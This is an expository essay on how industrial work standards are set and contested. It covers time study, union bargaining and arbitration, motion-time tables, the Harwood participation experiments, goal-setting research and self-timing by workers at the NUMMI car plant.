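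The employer was mainly responsible for the lack of an appeal, because an employer can agree to hear grievances about figures no matter who produced them. But a consultant can make this harder, as happened at Wolsey. Moulden was negotiating with a company that had bought its standard from consultants, and the people who understood the formula had no agreement with his union.

Job losses also depended on the employer and on demand. Joiner and Kennedy found that incentive plans frequently led to an immediate fall in employment, with older and slower workers most likely to lose their jobs. But in a wartime steel foundry that Bedaux's engineers reorganised, monthly output rose from 300 to 1,000 tons while the hours needed per ton halved, so total hours rose by about two-thirds. In a foundry with no new orders, the same saving would have cut total hours by half.

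Ramond's reforms offer a rough test of the complaint because the firm was still an outside consultancy and, according to Time, its system was basically unchanged apart from the concessions to labour. Workers now got the full bonus and understood the pay formula, their unions took part from the beginning, and Ramond's engineers got along with the unions. This counts against the idea that workers objected to consultants simply because they were outsiders. The evidence is weak, though, because much of it comes from Ramond, who was selling the reformed service and had good reason to blame his predecessor. He was also working in a war economy short of labour, with unions far stronger than the one at Wolsey had been.

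## Work standards negotiated by unions and employers

Most American unions that accepted incentive pay let the company's engineers set the standards and kept the right to challenge them, rather than setting them jointly with management. Union leaders told Joiner and Kennedy in the winter of 1940–41 that an official who had helped to set a rate could hardly represent a worker who complained about it, and that members might lose confidence in him. They also said that large companies had staffs of time-study experts, which unions could not afford to match.

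In the New York dress industry, a committee of workers from each craft met the employer as often as necessary to agree on a piece rate for each new garment. If they could not agree, a union agent joined them. If they still disagreed, an impartial bureau decided.

### From the contract to the grievance

Where the company sets the standard, the union first influences it through the contract. Under one auto-parts agreement, the engineer had to time the regular operator at "a pace he can maintain day after day without injury to himself". He then added a percentage for oiling, cleaning and fetching supplies, and another 10% for personal needs. A rubber company agreed to show workers how it had derived every standard.

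Very detailed rules can backfire. In the 1957 paper *Arbitration of Disputes Involving Incentive Problems*, Fairweather, an employers' lawyer, described a contract that required each time study to cover at least 20 repetitions of the job or last 30 minutes. A union steward searched the company's work sheets until he found a study that ran under 30 minutes and covered only 18 repetitions. The company cancelled the standard based on that study, timed the job again by the rules and set a considerably tighter one.

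Before a new standard took effect, some companies gave the union between 20 hours and two weeks' notice. Many employers preferred a trial period to advance notice, because a new job always seems underpaid until people have learned it. Under the auto-parts agreement, the company had to set a rate within 30 days of starting the job, and the union had until day 60 to review it. If the operator could not earn enough and a retiming showed the rate was wrong, he got back pay. A steel contract allowed a trial of up to 12 months before anyone could file a formal grievance. A long trial gives better evidence, but a worker can lose pay under a bad standard in the meantime, and the rubber agreement limited back pay to 60 days.

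A worker who still objects goes to the union steward, who takes the complaint to the foreman. In some plants the foreman could overrule the time-study engineer on the spot. Otherwise the complaint goes to senior management, and the company may retime the job with a union observer present.

Unions rarely won the right to make their own time studies, and employers fought over it for years. In *Otis Elevator Co*, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain, ordered the company to disclose the basis of a disputed standard at its plant in Yonkers, New York, and to let the union's experts time the job. The same question came up again in *General Electric Co* (1969), an NLRB case over a piece rate at a lamp plant in Ohio.

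If the two sides still disagree, many contracts send the case to an arbitrator, an outsider whose decision binds both. In *The Arbitration of Incentive Issues*, from the 1979 proceedings of the National Academy of Arbitrators, Rubin described hearing such cases in firehouses and plant cafeterias to be close to the job.

### Gomberg's argument for bargaining within the margin

William Gomberg, an engineer for the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, argued in *A Trade Union Analysis of Time Study* (1948) that a time study produces an estimate with a margin of error. Within that margin, the study gives no reason to prefer one number to another, so he concluded that the union and the employer should settle the number by bargaining.

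The drilling job described earlier had a standard of about 95 pieces an hour. If the true figure could be 5% higher or lower, the standard could be anything from about 90 to 100. Gomberg's argument supports bargaining within that range, but not a union's demand for 75 or a manager's demand for 116.

This position is more careful than Taylor's or that of the critics who dismissed time study altogether, because it gives both measurement and bargaining a role. One weakness is that the middle of the range is still the best estimate, so if the union always wins the looser end, its members' standards will be about 5% too loose on average. Another is that someone has to decide how wide the margin is, and the parties could bargain over that too.

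Fairweather made the employers' case against bargaining over work standards. He held that the time a job requires is a fact, and that people who make the same effort should earn the same extra pay, which they won't if one worker's steward bargains better than another's. He warned arbitrators against compromising between two observers' findings, which he thought would slowly destroy the fairness of the whole system.

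Gomberg's argument is strongest on the meaning of normal pace. More observations can reduce the error in an average time, but they can't determine how hard a normal worker ought to work. In 1945 the United Steelworkers and US Steel's main subsidiary defined normal pace as that of a man walking without a load on level ground at three miles an hour. The union found this definition unacceptable and, because the parties had chosen it themselves, was able to negotiate a contract without it by 1947.

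### How far observers disagree

Fairweather took his estimate of the rating error, plus or minus 5%, from H. Barrett Rogers, a professor at Northwestern University. Fairweather stressed that errors could be larger. He took the figure to mean that 68 standards in 100 would be within 5% of the correct time, 28 would be off by 5% to 10%, and four would be off by more than 10%.

He used these figures to advise managers to promise less than they intended to deliver. For example, a company that wants its workers to earn 25% above base pay should guarantee only 20% in the contract. But a standard that is 5% too tight would cut the worker's bonus to 18.75%, which is below the guarantee. By Fairweather's figures, about 16 standards in 100 are tighter still, so at least that many would break the guarantee on jobs done entirely by hand, even though the engineers had been honest.

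Rogers's figure was one expert's estimate. Das, Smith and colleagues (1993), in *Situational Factors Affecting Performance‐rating Ability*, had 28 analysts from five companies rate the same filmed workers. Accuracy differed significantly between companies. The analysts also rated machining, which they knew, more accurately than unfamiliar sheet-metal work. This supports the workers' old complaint about experts who don't know the trade.

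The analysts were least consistent when they rated slow work, at 60% to 80% of normal pace. A worker who wants a loose standard slows down when the engineer arrives, into the range that engineers judge least reliably. Analysts who used time standards for planning were more consistent than those who used them to set incentive pay, which surprised the researchers. Whether the shop had a union made no significant difference, although a test of 28 people could easily miss a small effect.

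### Tables of motion times

Engineers had two responses to rating error, one of which was training. Martin recommended that observers practise on films of workers whose pace was already agreed, and that they keep retraining, because even qualified observers' ratings drift.

The other reply was to stop rating workers. In a predetermined time system, the engineer looks up the time for each basic motion in a table and adds up the times, so nobody has to judge whether the worker was fast or slow. To put a dowel pin into a wooden panel, for instance, a worker reaches for the pin, grasps it, carries it to the hole, inserts it and lets go. The table gives a time for each motion, depending on factors such as the distance and the size of the pin. Between 1938 and about 1945, RCA Victor trained nearly 220 engineers to use one such system, Work-Factor, in plants with about 10,000 employees.

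Fairweather thought the tables would help arbitrators because "all the cards are face up". The union can see which motions the engineer listed and argue that he left one out, but it can't see how he arrives at a rating.

Martin reported two criticisms of the tables. H. O. Davidson compared three of the systems and found they differed so much that, if one was accurate, the others could not be. Gerald Nadler explained why companies nevertheless said the tables worked. An analyst would calculate a standard, management and the union would bargain over it, and the analyst would then rewrite his list of motions to produce the agreed number.

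Martin, who had used two of the systems for more than ten years, answered that the systems should be compared on the total for a job, not on single motions. He had found that well-trained analysts using different systems came within 5% of each other on these totals. He denied that he or his colleagues had ever adjusted an analysis to fit a desired result. Once, when an arbitrator loosened one of his standards, Martin recorded the extra time separately. He conceded that the systems lacked a scientific foundation but defended them on practical grounds.

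Gomberg's deeper objection, in the 1979 proceedings, was that the tables still depend on rating but conceal it from everyone except the "priest experts". Somebody had to decide what pace the times in the table represent, and a union that accepts the table accepts that decision.

He had been the letter carriers' expert in a dispute over whether the US Postal Service could set standards for mail delivery from a table system called Methods Time Measurement. In August 1976 the arbitrator, Sylvester Garrett, ruled that it could not without the union's agreement. Garrett could not review the studies behind the table, and he would not accept a normal pace that was not based on letter carriers' work. But he also rejected the engineer Mitchell Fein's argument that the pace people already worked at must be the fair one.

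The tables can therefore make standards consistent from one job to the next, which a series of separate bargains cannot, but they do not show how demanding the standards should be overall. A union and an employer could bargain over that once, when they adopt the table, and leave the engineers to apply it. Fairweather described a similar arrangement in shoe manufacturing. The contract included a book of pattern outlines, each with an agreed rate, and the arbitrator only had to find the outline most like the new pattern and adjust for the differences.

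### An outsider whom both sides choose

An arbitrator is an outside expert in the sense used so far, but the union and the employer choose the arbitrator together, usually split the fee, and agree in advance to accept the decision.

According to Rubin, the people at a hearing want to know whether a standard is too loose, too tight or loose enough. If the parties ask whether the standard is "adequate", the arbitrator may be able only to leave it alone or loosen it. If they ask whether it is "proper", he may also tighten it, so a worker who complains risks ending up worse off. Some company engineers asked for the question to be whether the standard was adequate. Rubin admired this because it showed that they would stand by their own figures, and he thought it gave workers confidence.

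Rubin preferred the company to begin by explaining how it had built the standard. The union then said what was wrong with it, even if its whole case was that the worker "can't make out". Rubin then went to the job with the company's observation sheets and a stopwatch. He watched many more repetitions than the company's engineers usually did, and often found that they had left too early to see tasks that came up only occasionally. He also watched other jobs in the plant whose standards both sides accepted, to learn what they meant by a normal pace. Then he worked out his own standard.

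Rubin's figure never matched the company's exactly. The parties typically agreed that he had confirmed the company's standard if his figure came within a set tolerance, either 5% or 10%. If the engineer and the arbitrator both judge pace with the error Fairweather described, and their errors are unrelated, their figures will differ by more than 5% about half the time and by more than 10% about one time in six. Chance would therefore decide many rulings under the 5% tolerance. Rubin's errors should have been smaller than those Fairweather described, because he observed for longer and made comparisons with other jobs.

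In the steel industry, the Board of Arbitration for US Steel and the Steelworkers judged work standards mainly by what workers earned, rather than with a stopwatch. Dybeck, a lawyer who chaired the board, explained that it refused to act as another industrial engineer. If the company expected a new standard to yield 30% above base pay and workers earned only 5% above it over a representative period, the board could infer that the standard was unfair unless someone showed otherwise.

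Fairweather thought earnings were poor evidence because workers control them. They can hold back until the arbitrator loosens the standard and then speed up. He cited a spot-welder who took each part out of the machine and turned it around between welds while the engineer timed him. Once he had his standard, the welder made both welds without removing the part, in about half the time. When someone at the hearing called his first method clumsy, the welder replied, "We always do spot-welding jobs that way when we are being timestudied." The steel board's approach partly met Fairweather's objection, since it trusted earnings only where workers were cooperating, but cooperation is also hard to prove.

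In 1969 three steel arbitrators wrote the standard themselves, after joint committees at 11 companies had failed to agree on who should get incentive pay and how much. The panel ruled that workers who directly controlled output should be able to earn 35% above base pay, those with a less direct effect 23%, and a new third group 12%. Gomberg praised the award for ignoring engineering doctrine.

Arbitrators also have an interest in being hired again. Rubin wrote that they rarely hear whether they did well and have to infer it from being rehired. A Bedaux engineer had to please only the employer to be rehired, but an arbitrator who favours one side will lose the other's consent. He may therefore aim for a figure that both sides will accept, even if it is not the most accurate. Unions also tended to distrust the people best qualified to check a time study. According to the National Academy of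 Arbitrators, unions often passed over technically trained arbitrators as "management-oriented".

### The German works council

American unions had to win each of these rights in a contract. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act of 1972 gives works councils the right to decide piece rates, bonus rates and similar performance pay jointly with the employer, including the money value of each unit. All the employees of a workplace elect its council. The employer cannot lawfully impose a rate and leave workers to file a grievance. The right does not apply where a statute or collective agreement already settles the matter, or where employees have not elected a council.

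If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side names the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an impartial chair. If they cannot, a labour court appoints one. The chair votes only if the other members deadlock in a first vote. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement between the parties, although a labour court can set it aside if the board exceeded its discretion.

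The employer pays for the board, but it cannot choose the chair alone or stop the board from deciding. Paying therefore gives the employer much less influence than it gave Bedaux's clients.

### Warehouse quotas

Most American warehouse workers have no union to negotiate their quotas, but several states have passed laws that make employers disclose them. California's law, in force since January 2022, covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of any quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty for falling short. They may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or working safely. Workers who think a quota has prevented any of these can ask for a copy of it and for 90 days of data on their own speed. New York, Minnesota,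 Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon said it had no fixed quotas there and judged workers against their peers, and it appealed. Disclosure laws are hard to apply when a worker's target depends on how fast everyone else is going, because the employer can deny that there is a number to disclose.

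Disclosure also gives workers much less than negotiation does. The break and safety rules forbid the worst quotas, but within those limits the employer still chooses the number. One of Rubin's cases concerned order pickers in a large warehouse. The company had set the average time per item some years before and had since changed the shelving, the mix of goods and the size of the orders, so the average no longer fitted the job. Under a disclosure law, those pickers would have learned what their standard was, but they needed someone with the authority to examine it.

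### Bargaining power and the absent customer

One objection to negotiation is that the stronger side will get the number it wants, whatever the facts. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the union side. Fairweather quoted Solomon Barkin, the textile union's research director, who wrote that unions preferred to keep the opportunity to negotiate work standards because they could win extra wage concessions that way. Gomberg admitted that a union's call for fairness could conceal a demand for more pay, and that unions had used such calls to get around wage controls during the Second World War.

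Arbitration limits the influence of bargaining power but does not remove it. Unions lost cases when they could not find a fault in the company's study. In one case, the arbitrator Harry Platt upheld a rate because five time studies supported it, including one that the union and the company had made together. But Rubin insisted that an arbitrator must apply the parties' own idea of a fair pace, however they arrived at it. He noted that the accepted pace in newspaper production differed from that on a car assembly line. The arbitrator will therefore preserve an easy pace that a strong union has won or a hard one that a strong employer has imposed.

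Leaving the standard to the employer, though, gives one side all the power over the decision. Competition also limits what either side can win. Joiner and Kennedy found that unionised textile mills generally had to follow the workloads of mills without unions to stay in business. In several cases, the union still won a promise that nobody would lose a job or any earnings when the workload rose.

Taylor's complaint that the public is not represented in these negotiations is harder to answer. In the men's clothing industry, the union and the employers' associations agreed minimum labour costs for each grade of garment, so that competing firms could not undercut one another on wages. This protected workers, but customers could not avoid the cost by buying from another unionised firm. Limiting the arbitrator's question to whether a standard should be loosened also tends to raise costs. The German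 conciliation board does not solve this problem, because the law requires it to weigh the interests of the business and its employees but does not mention customers.

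## Experiments on letting workers help set the standard

Unions and employers who negotiated work standards could seldom tell what effect the negotiation had, because plants that bargained also differed from those that didn't in their products, pay and managers. Psychologists tried to isolate the effect by letting some people help set a standard, assigning a standard to others, and comparing the results.

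Helping to set a standard could improve a worker's measured result in three ways. Suppose the drill operator described earlier talks to the engineer, who plans to set the standard at 95 pieces an hour. The operator may point out that the clamp sticks, and the engineer can improve the standard by repairing the clamp or allowing for it. The operator may accept the figure more readily because he had a say in it, and try harder to reach it. Or he may talk the engineer down to 85 pieces, and then appear to be 12% above standard while still drilling 95. The employer gains from a better standard or a more willing operator, but an easier standard only raises the wage bill.

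### The Harwood pyjama factory

The best-known experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood Manufacturing Corporation's factory in Marion, Virginia. Harwood's owner, Alfred Marrow, was a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who thought democratic groups were more efficient than autocratic ones. Lewin's former students had been testing this idea at Marion for several years. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, one of those students, described the 1947 experiment in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (Coch and French, 1948).

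Harwood paid piece rates and used time study to convert every job into units. One unit was a minute of standard work, much like the Bedaux B, and the output standard was 60 units an hour. The factory often changed people's jobs. Of several hundred experienced operators who had met the standard before a change, only 38% got back to 60 units an hour. The others stayed below it or quit.

Coch and French compared four groups whose jobs were about to change slightly. The pressers, for example, had stacked finished pyjamas on a flat piece of cardboard and now had to stack them in a box. Managers called the 18 pressers to a meeting, told them that competition made the change and a new piece rate necessary, and answered questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives, who helped to design the new job and set its rate. In two smaller groups, all the workers helped to design the job and set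 the rate.

| Part in the decision | Workers | Output after the change | Resignations in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Fell by about a third and stayed there for 30 days | 3 |
| Through representatives | 13 | Back to the standard in about two weeks | 0 |
| Everyone | 8 and 7 | Recovered within days, then rose about 15% above the old level | 0 |

The pressers were hostile to their supervisor and to the methods engineer, held back their output and filed grievances about the new rate. The company checked the rate and found it was "a little loose". The case supports the argument from consent, because the pressers were protesting against a standard that slightly favoured them.

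About ten weeks later, Coch and French moved the 13 remaining pressers to another new job, and this time let all of them take part. Their output recovered quickly and rose above its earlier level, and nobody quit in the next 19 days.

### What else differed between the groups

Three of the 18 pressers resigned, and none of the 28 workers in the other groups did. If three of the 46 workers had resigned at random, all three would have been pressers about one time in 19. That figure overstates the evidence, because people who work side by side influence one another. One angry presser could have persuaded two friends to leave, so the experiment may be better treated as a comparison of four groups than of 46 workers.

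The groups also did different jobs, and it is unclear whether Coch and French assigned them to treatments at random. *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, a management article on the experiment, says the groups were roughly alike in efficiency and cohesiveness, but a cohesive group can unite against management as easily as behind it. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, point out that Lewin had already written about the pressers' strong group feeling. The pressers kept output down to 50 units and picked on a woman who produced more, who reached 92 after the group broke up. Pressers with that history might have resisted any change, however managers presented it.

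The later trial partly answers this objection, because the same people behaved differently when they took part. But several of the original 18, possibly including the most discontented, were no longer there, and the job had changed again.

Besides letting the experimental groups participate, managers showed them vividly why costs had to fall, telling them that a finished garment now sold for half its price a year earlier. The pressers got only a brief explanation. Bartlem and Locke (1981) argued in *The Coch and French Study* that, because of differences like this, the results could not be credited to participation alone. A worker who understands why the job has to change may cooperate even if no one asks for her opinion.

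Another problem is that Harwood measured output against the standard time for each job, so a looser standard would raise recorded output even if production stayed the same. Suppose the standard time is six minutes a dozen, so that ten dozen an hour count as 60 units. If the workers persuade the engineer to allow 6.9 minutes, the same ten dozen count as 69 units. That is a 15% rise, as large as the one in the full-participation groups, although the workers have made no more pyjamas than before. Harwood wanted to cut costs and its engineer still timed the jobs, so a rate that loose seems unlikely. But a smaller concession could explain part of the gain, and only a count of garments or an independent retiming could rule that out.

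All three effects of participation could therefore have contributed to the results, and the experiment could not separate them. Greater acceptance has the best support, since an easier standard would not by itself explain why the pressers complained about a loose one. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen (2017) doubt even this effect in *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research*. They suggest that workers may have hidden their criticism for fear that the researchers would tell management, and that few may have resigned because there were few other jobs nearby. But the shortage of jobs does not explain the difference between groups well, because the pressers lived in the same town and some of them left anyway.

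### The union that nobody told

Harwood's workers already had representatives who could negotiate piece rates. They had voted in 1946 to join the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, where Gomberg was the engineer. The union and the company completed their agreement in his office on 31 December 1946, about six months before the experiment probably began.

In a 1966 exchange, the management scholar Warren Bennis wrote that the union had completely supported the experiment. Gomberg replied that the union had not known about it. Marrow thought this improbable but confirmed that there had been no announcement and the company had treated the research as part of normal plant procedure. An early draft of Coch and French's paper mentioned that a strong union represented the workers, but the published version mentions the union only once, in connection with a dispute over status.

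Desmond and Wilson conclude that the researchers assumed workers and managers shared one interest, and so saw little need for a union. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen make the related criticism that workers helped choose the means, but management had already chosen the goal of higher efficiency.

None of this changes the output figures, but it limits what we can conclude from them about negotiation. The Harwood groups of seven or eight people discussed the rate with their employer's engineer, without their union, so they had little power to refuse it. They took part in the decision, but management could still have made it alone.

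### The Norwegian shoe factory

French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås tried to repeat the result in a Norwegian shoe factory. *An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (1960) reports their study of nine groups of four workers who were changing to new products. Five groups helped decide matters such as which products each would make, and some of them also discussed how to divide the work and train for it. The other four groups took no part in decisions about the change.

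The groups that took part produced no more than the others, but their attitudes to management and their jobs tended to be better, mainly among workers who thought it proper for people in their position to share in such decisions.

The researchers explained the output result by saying that these decisions had little to do with how much anyone produced. This is plausible, since choosing which shoe to make does not show anyone how to make it faster. But it also means that the study did not repeat the most important part of Harwood, where workers helped to set the piece rate. The Norwegian experiment could therefore test whether people felt better about a change and whether they worked harder as a result, but not whether workers' involvement leads to a better or an easier output standard.

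With only nine groups, the study could also have missed a moderate rise in output. But a gain as large and quick as the one at Harwood should have been visible, so the study counts against the idea that consulting people about almost anything makes them produce more.

### Goals people set and goals they are given

Later psychologists asked whether people work harder for a goal they helped set than for the same goal set by someone else. Gary Latham found in several studies that helping to set the goal made little difference. He kept the goals equally difficult by giving each person in the assigned group a goal that someone in the participating group had already agreed to. However, Miriam Erez, who worked in Israel, found that people who discussed a goal were more committed to it and performed better.

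*It Was Science at Its Best*, a look back by SIOP, the American society for industrial psychologists, describes how Latham and Erez agreed to settle the matter. They reviewed each other's studies and designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. Locke, whose defence of Taylor appeared earlier, was not neutral, because he had already published doubts about the benefits of participation. But Erez had helped design the experiments, so she had a chance, before the results came in, to object to anything that favoured Latham.

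When Erez and Latham compared their procedures, they found that they had assigned goals differently. Erez's experimenters simply told people the goal, an approach the researchers called "tell". Latham's also gave a reason for the goal and encouraged people to believe they could reach it, which the researchers called "tell and sell". At the drilling factory, a manager who tells would post a notice demanding 95 pieces an hour. One who tells and sells would explain how the engineer arrived at 95 and add that most operators reach it with practice.

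Latham, Erez and Locke (1988) reported four experiments in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists*. Latham expected assigned goals to work as well as jointly set goals of equal difficulty, while Erez expected jointly set goals to work better. People who received a curt order, as in Erez's method, were less committed and performed worse than people who had helped to set the goal. When the experimenter gave a reason for the goal, as in Latham's method, the difference largely disappeared. Smaller procedural details also mattered, such as whether people had chosen a personal goal before receiving the assigned one.

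This is much better evidence about acceptance than Harwood provides, because the experimenters varied the explanation separately from participation. It suggests that some of what Coch and French credited to participation may have come from the fuller explanation. Explaining a decision fully also gives employers an easier way to win acceptance than sharing the decision.

However, the participants in the 1988 experiments were students with no wages at stake and no reason to distrust the experimenter. Managers at Harwood had also given the pressers a reason, though a less vivid one, and it did not persuade them. A worker whose last employer cut the rate after promising not to would have good reason to doubt any explanation. The experiments don't show how well an explanation works when the person giving it profits from a tight standard.

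Because the experiment kept the goals equally difficult, it could not show whether participants would have made their goal easier than the assigned group's if allowed. It also could not test a main reason for consulting experienced workers, which is that their knowledge may make the goal more accurate, as when a machine operator tells the engineer about a clamp that sticks.

Workers who help set their goals sometimes choose harder ones than their supervisors would, as Latham and Gary Yukl found in 1975 among logging crews with little schooling. But workers have more reason to resist a demanding standard when it is a piece rate, since agreeing to it may lose them money every week.

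### The wider evidence

John Wagner's meta-analysis, *Participation's Effects on Performance and Satisfaction* (1994), found that participation had a positive average effect on both performance and satisfaction, but that the effect was small enough to make its practical value doubtful. Wagner and Richard Gooding had earlier found much larger effects in studies where the same people reported how much they participated and how well they performed. That method is weak because someone who likes her job may give a favourable answer to both questions.

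Readers cannot tell from Wagner's average whether gains came from a better standard, greater acceptance or an easier standard, because the studies covered many kinds of decisions and most did not check the standard itself. A small average is also consistent with large gains in workplaces where employees know something managers need to know and no gain where they don't.

*Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Participation* (Latham, Winters and Locke, 1994) separated the effects of helping to set a goal from those of helping to work out how to reach it. Helping to set the goal made no difference to performance, but people who worked out their methods in a group did better than those who worked alone, because they found better methods and became more confident that they could do the task. The workers at Harwood had helped to design the job as well as the piece rate, so part of the 15% gain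 may have come from improvements to the work that the engineer would not have thought of.

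## Workers timing their own jobs at the NUMMI car plant

At Harwood, small groups discussed the piece rate with the company's engineer, but he still timed the jobs. In the 1980s, assembly workers at the NUMMI car plant in Fremont, California, timed their own jobs.

General Motors (GM) opened the plant in 1963 and closed it in 1982. It was among GM's worst plants for productivity and quality. Absenteeism ran at 20% to 25%, and more than 700 grievances were pending when it closed. In 1984 it reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture in which GM supplied the building and Toyota designed the cars and ran production. The United Auto Workers (UAW) still represented the workers, about 85% of whom had worked there under GM.

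### Who held the stopwatch

The management scholar Paul Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992) drew on interviews with 16 managers, workers and union officials. Under GM, the plant had 82 industrial engineers. Joel Smith, a UAW representative, told Adler that an engineer would shut himself in an office, calculate a job's time from a manual and hand the result to the foreman. The foreman redesigned the job to his liking, and the worker did it his own way once the foreman had gone. The union committeeman was the only worker with a stopwatch, which he used to argue with management.

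NUMMI had no industrial engineers to prescribe methods. It organised production workers into teams of about six under a team leader, who was an hourly worker and a union member. Managers taught the workers to analyse their jobs, and the workers timed one another working at a pace they could keep up. They weren't allowed to run between stations. They took the performance they thought best, broke it into small parts and looked for ways to improve each part.

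The team leader then compared the result with the best performance of the team on the other shift. Once the two teams agreed on a common method, they wrote it on a chart beside the workstation, and everyone had to follow it to the second until someone proposed a better one. Ted Holman, a team leader in the body shop, thought only the person doing a job could see everything that mattered, such as the height of the parts or the position of a hose. Taylor had also wanted workers' knowledge, but he wanted specialists to collect it and write the instructions.

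This procedure did away with rating, because the team started from its best performance instead of estimating a normal one. But a good performance by a young worker may be too fast for an older one. Bob Silva, a team leader in the People's Caucus, the union's opposition group, complained that managers would ask his older colleagues why they couldn't match the many young workers on the night shift.

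According to Parker and Slaughter (1989), in *Management's "Ideal" Concept*, a worker who found an easier way to do a job had to share it and get approval from the group leader, the lowest rank of management, before using it. The contract also let the group leader change a standard, and a worker who objected could appeal to a committee of two managers and two union representatives. Either side could then ask for a final decision from the UAW's regional director and William Usery, a former US Secretary of Labor who advised NUMMI's management.

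NUMMI's workers had a much larger part in writing their standards than the union members whose cases Rubin heard, but they had fewer ways to fight a standard they disliked. Their union had given up the right to strike over work standards and could not take disputes about them to an ordinary arbitrator.

### What the plant achieved

John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, compared the plant with GM's old Fremont plant, GM's Framingham plant and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan, the model for NUMMI. His adjusted figures allow for differences in car size, options, welding and workers' relief time.

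| Plant | Labour hours per car | Adjusted hours | *Consumer Reports* reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| GM Fremont | 43.1 | 29.1 | 2.6–3.0 |
| NUMMI | 20.8 | 19.6 | 3.6–3.8 |
| Toyota Takaoka | 18.0 | 18.0 | 3.8–4.0 |

NUMMI needed 52% fewer hours per car than GM had at Fremont, but only 33% fewer after adjustments. The adjusted Fremont figure is 29.1 hours, made up of 24.2 hours of hourly labour and 4.9 of salaried labour; the total of 48.5 in Adler's draft appears to be a misprint.

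Absence fell to about 3%, compared with nearly 9% at GM, Ford and Chrysler plants. Adler (1996) reported in *Teams at NUMMI* that, in the company's own surveys, the share of workers satisfied with their job and environment rose from 65% in 1985 to 90% in 1991. Even the plant's critics told him they preferred it to the old plant.

The improvements in absenteeism and grievances are less impressive than they look. NUMMI treated any three absences within 90 days as an offence, whatever the reason, and fired workers who kept offending. Workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years, but disputes over work standards went through a separate appeal procedure.

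### What else had changed

The workers were mostly the same, but they came back with a strong reason to cooperate. At the end of 1983, 40% of those who had lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed, and those who had found work in other industries had taken pay cuts averaging about 40%. NUMMI also put applicants through three days of tests and interviews, though it rejected few of them. George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, did not think fear explained the results. He said closings at plenty of other plants had not produced such gains, because managers there had never changed their approach.

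NUMMI also removed the workers' main reasons for hiding how fast they could go. It paid by the hour, so managers had no piece rate to cut, and its contract promised no layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival. When sales fell in 1987, the plant had 264 more workers than it needed. Managers kept them all. They assigned 100 to improvement projects and preparations for a new car, and used the other 164 places to rotate the whole workforce through training.

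The production system was new as well. Departments made parts only when the next department needed them, which exposed defects quickly, and a worker who saw a problem could pull a cord to stop the line. Production workers had one job classification instead of more than 80. They were also building a car that Toyota already knew how to make.

Adler's interviews cannot separate the effect of self-timing from all this, and he called his conclusions provisional. Christian Berggren, who studied Volvo's factories, wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint* that Mazda's plant at Flat Rock, Michigan, and a GM–Suzuki plant in Ontario followed the same ideas about production control and work design as NUMMI, but had much poorer results. A manager at Flat Rock told him the plant had "a very unhappy workforce".

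### Writing the method and deciding the pace

A team at NUMMI could decide how to fit a part but not how often a car arrived. Managers adjusted the interval between cars, called the takt time, to match sales. During 1987 they lengthened it from 54 to 78 seconds. The contract required them to consult the union about the pace of work, but Adler wrote that no worker or team had any control over that pace because each department depended so closely on the next.

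Suppose each member of a six-person team does 57 seconds of work per car, or 342 seconds in all, and the takt time is 60 seconds. If sales rise and managers shorten the takt time to 54 seconds, the team has at most 324 seconds per car. The team must then save 18 seconds, or the plant must add a worker. The team can choose which movements to cut, but it can't keep the old line speed or hire a seventh member.

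Workers did not necessarily get to rest in the time a better method saved. Parker and Slaughter quoted an example from Yasuhiro Monden, whose book on Toyota's methods they called the NUMMI managers' Bible. In a team of six, five workers are busy for a full minute and the sixth has 45 seconds to spare. Monden advised leaving the spare time with the sixth worker, rather than giving everyone 7.5 seconds, while the team looked for further savings. Once they had found another 15 seconds, five people could do all the work.

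Workers at NUMMI worked harder than workers had under GM. GM's standards had kept an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds in every minute, and 35 was not uncommon in practice. NUMMI aimed for about 57. This could account for much of the productivity gain. The adjusted hours of hourly labour per car fell from 24.2 to 16.3. If the old workforce had been busy for 57 seconds a minute instead of 45, with no improvement in methods, the figure would have fallen to about 19.1, a reduction roughly two-thirds as large as the actual one. Starting from 35 seconds, it would have fallen to 14.9, more than the whole drop. The calculation is rough because not every hourly worker was on the line. Working harder also does not explain why the cars were more reliable.

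### "Management by stress"

Parker and Slaughter, who wrote for union members, called the system "management by stress". Managers removed spare parts and spare workers until something broke down, fixed the weak point and tightened the system again. Parker and Slaughter said that engineers, supervisors and team leaders chosen by management had designed most of the jobs, so later recruits received a finished procedure. The workers' remaining influence amounted to being "organized to time-study themselves". Once a worker revealed a faster method, management could require it of everyone.

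Some of the workers Adler interviewed agreed. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, saw no reason to report spare seconds when managers would only fill them with more work. Lamar Huntzinger liked the idea of analysing his own job, but said the written standard often left out tasks such as replacing a broken tool. Silva had heard from a team whose group leader told them to use the night shift's method. They were free to reanalyse the job themselves but had no time.

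Parker and Slaughter also dismissed the right to stop the line as an illusion, because anyone who used it often would attract management's attention. Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing, said that workers on the final assembly line pulled the cord about 100 times a day and stopped the line for about 30 minutes a shift. If so, the right was real at the time, though Silva complained that group leaders sometimes restarted the line without asking what was wrong. Adler's later interviews suggested that this problem was temporary.

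Adler replied that critics could not easily explain away the fact that 90% of workers said they were satisfied and over 90% made suggestions. He distinguished a "despotic" form of Taylorism, in which engineers impose the standard, from a "democratic" one, in which workers help develop it. He argued that workers accepted the discipline because they could see that the methods suited the work and that the plant had to compete.

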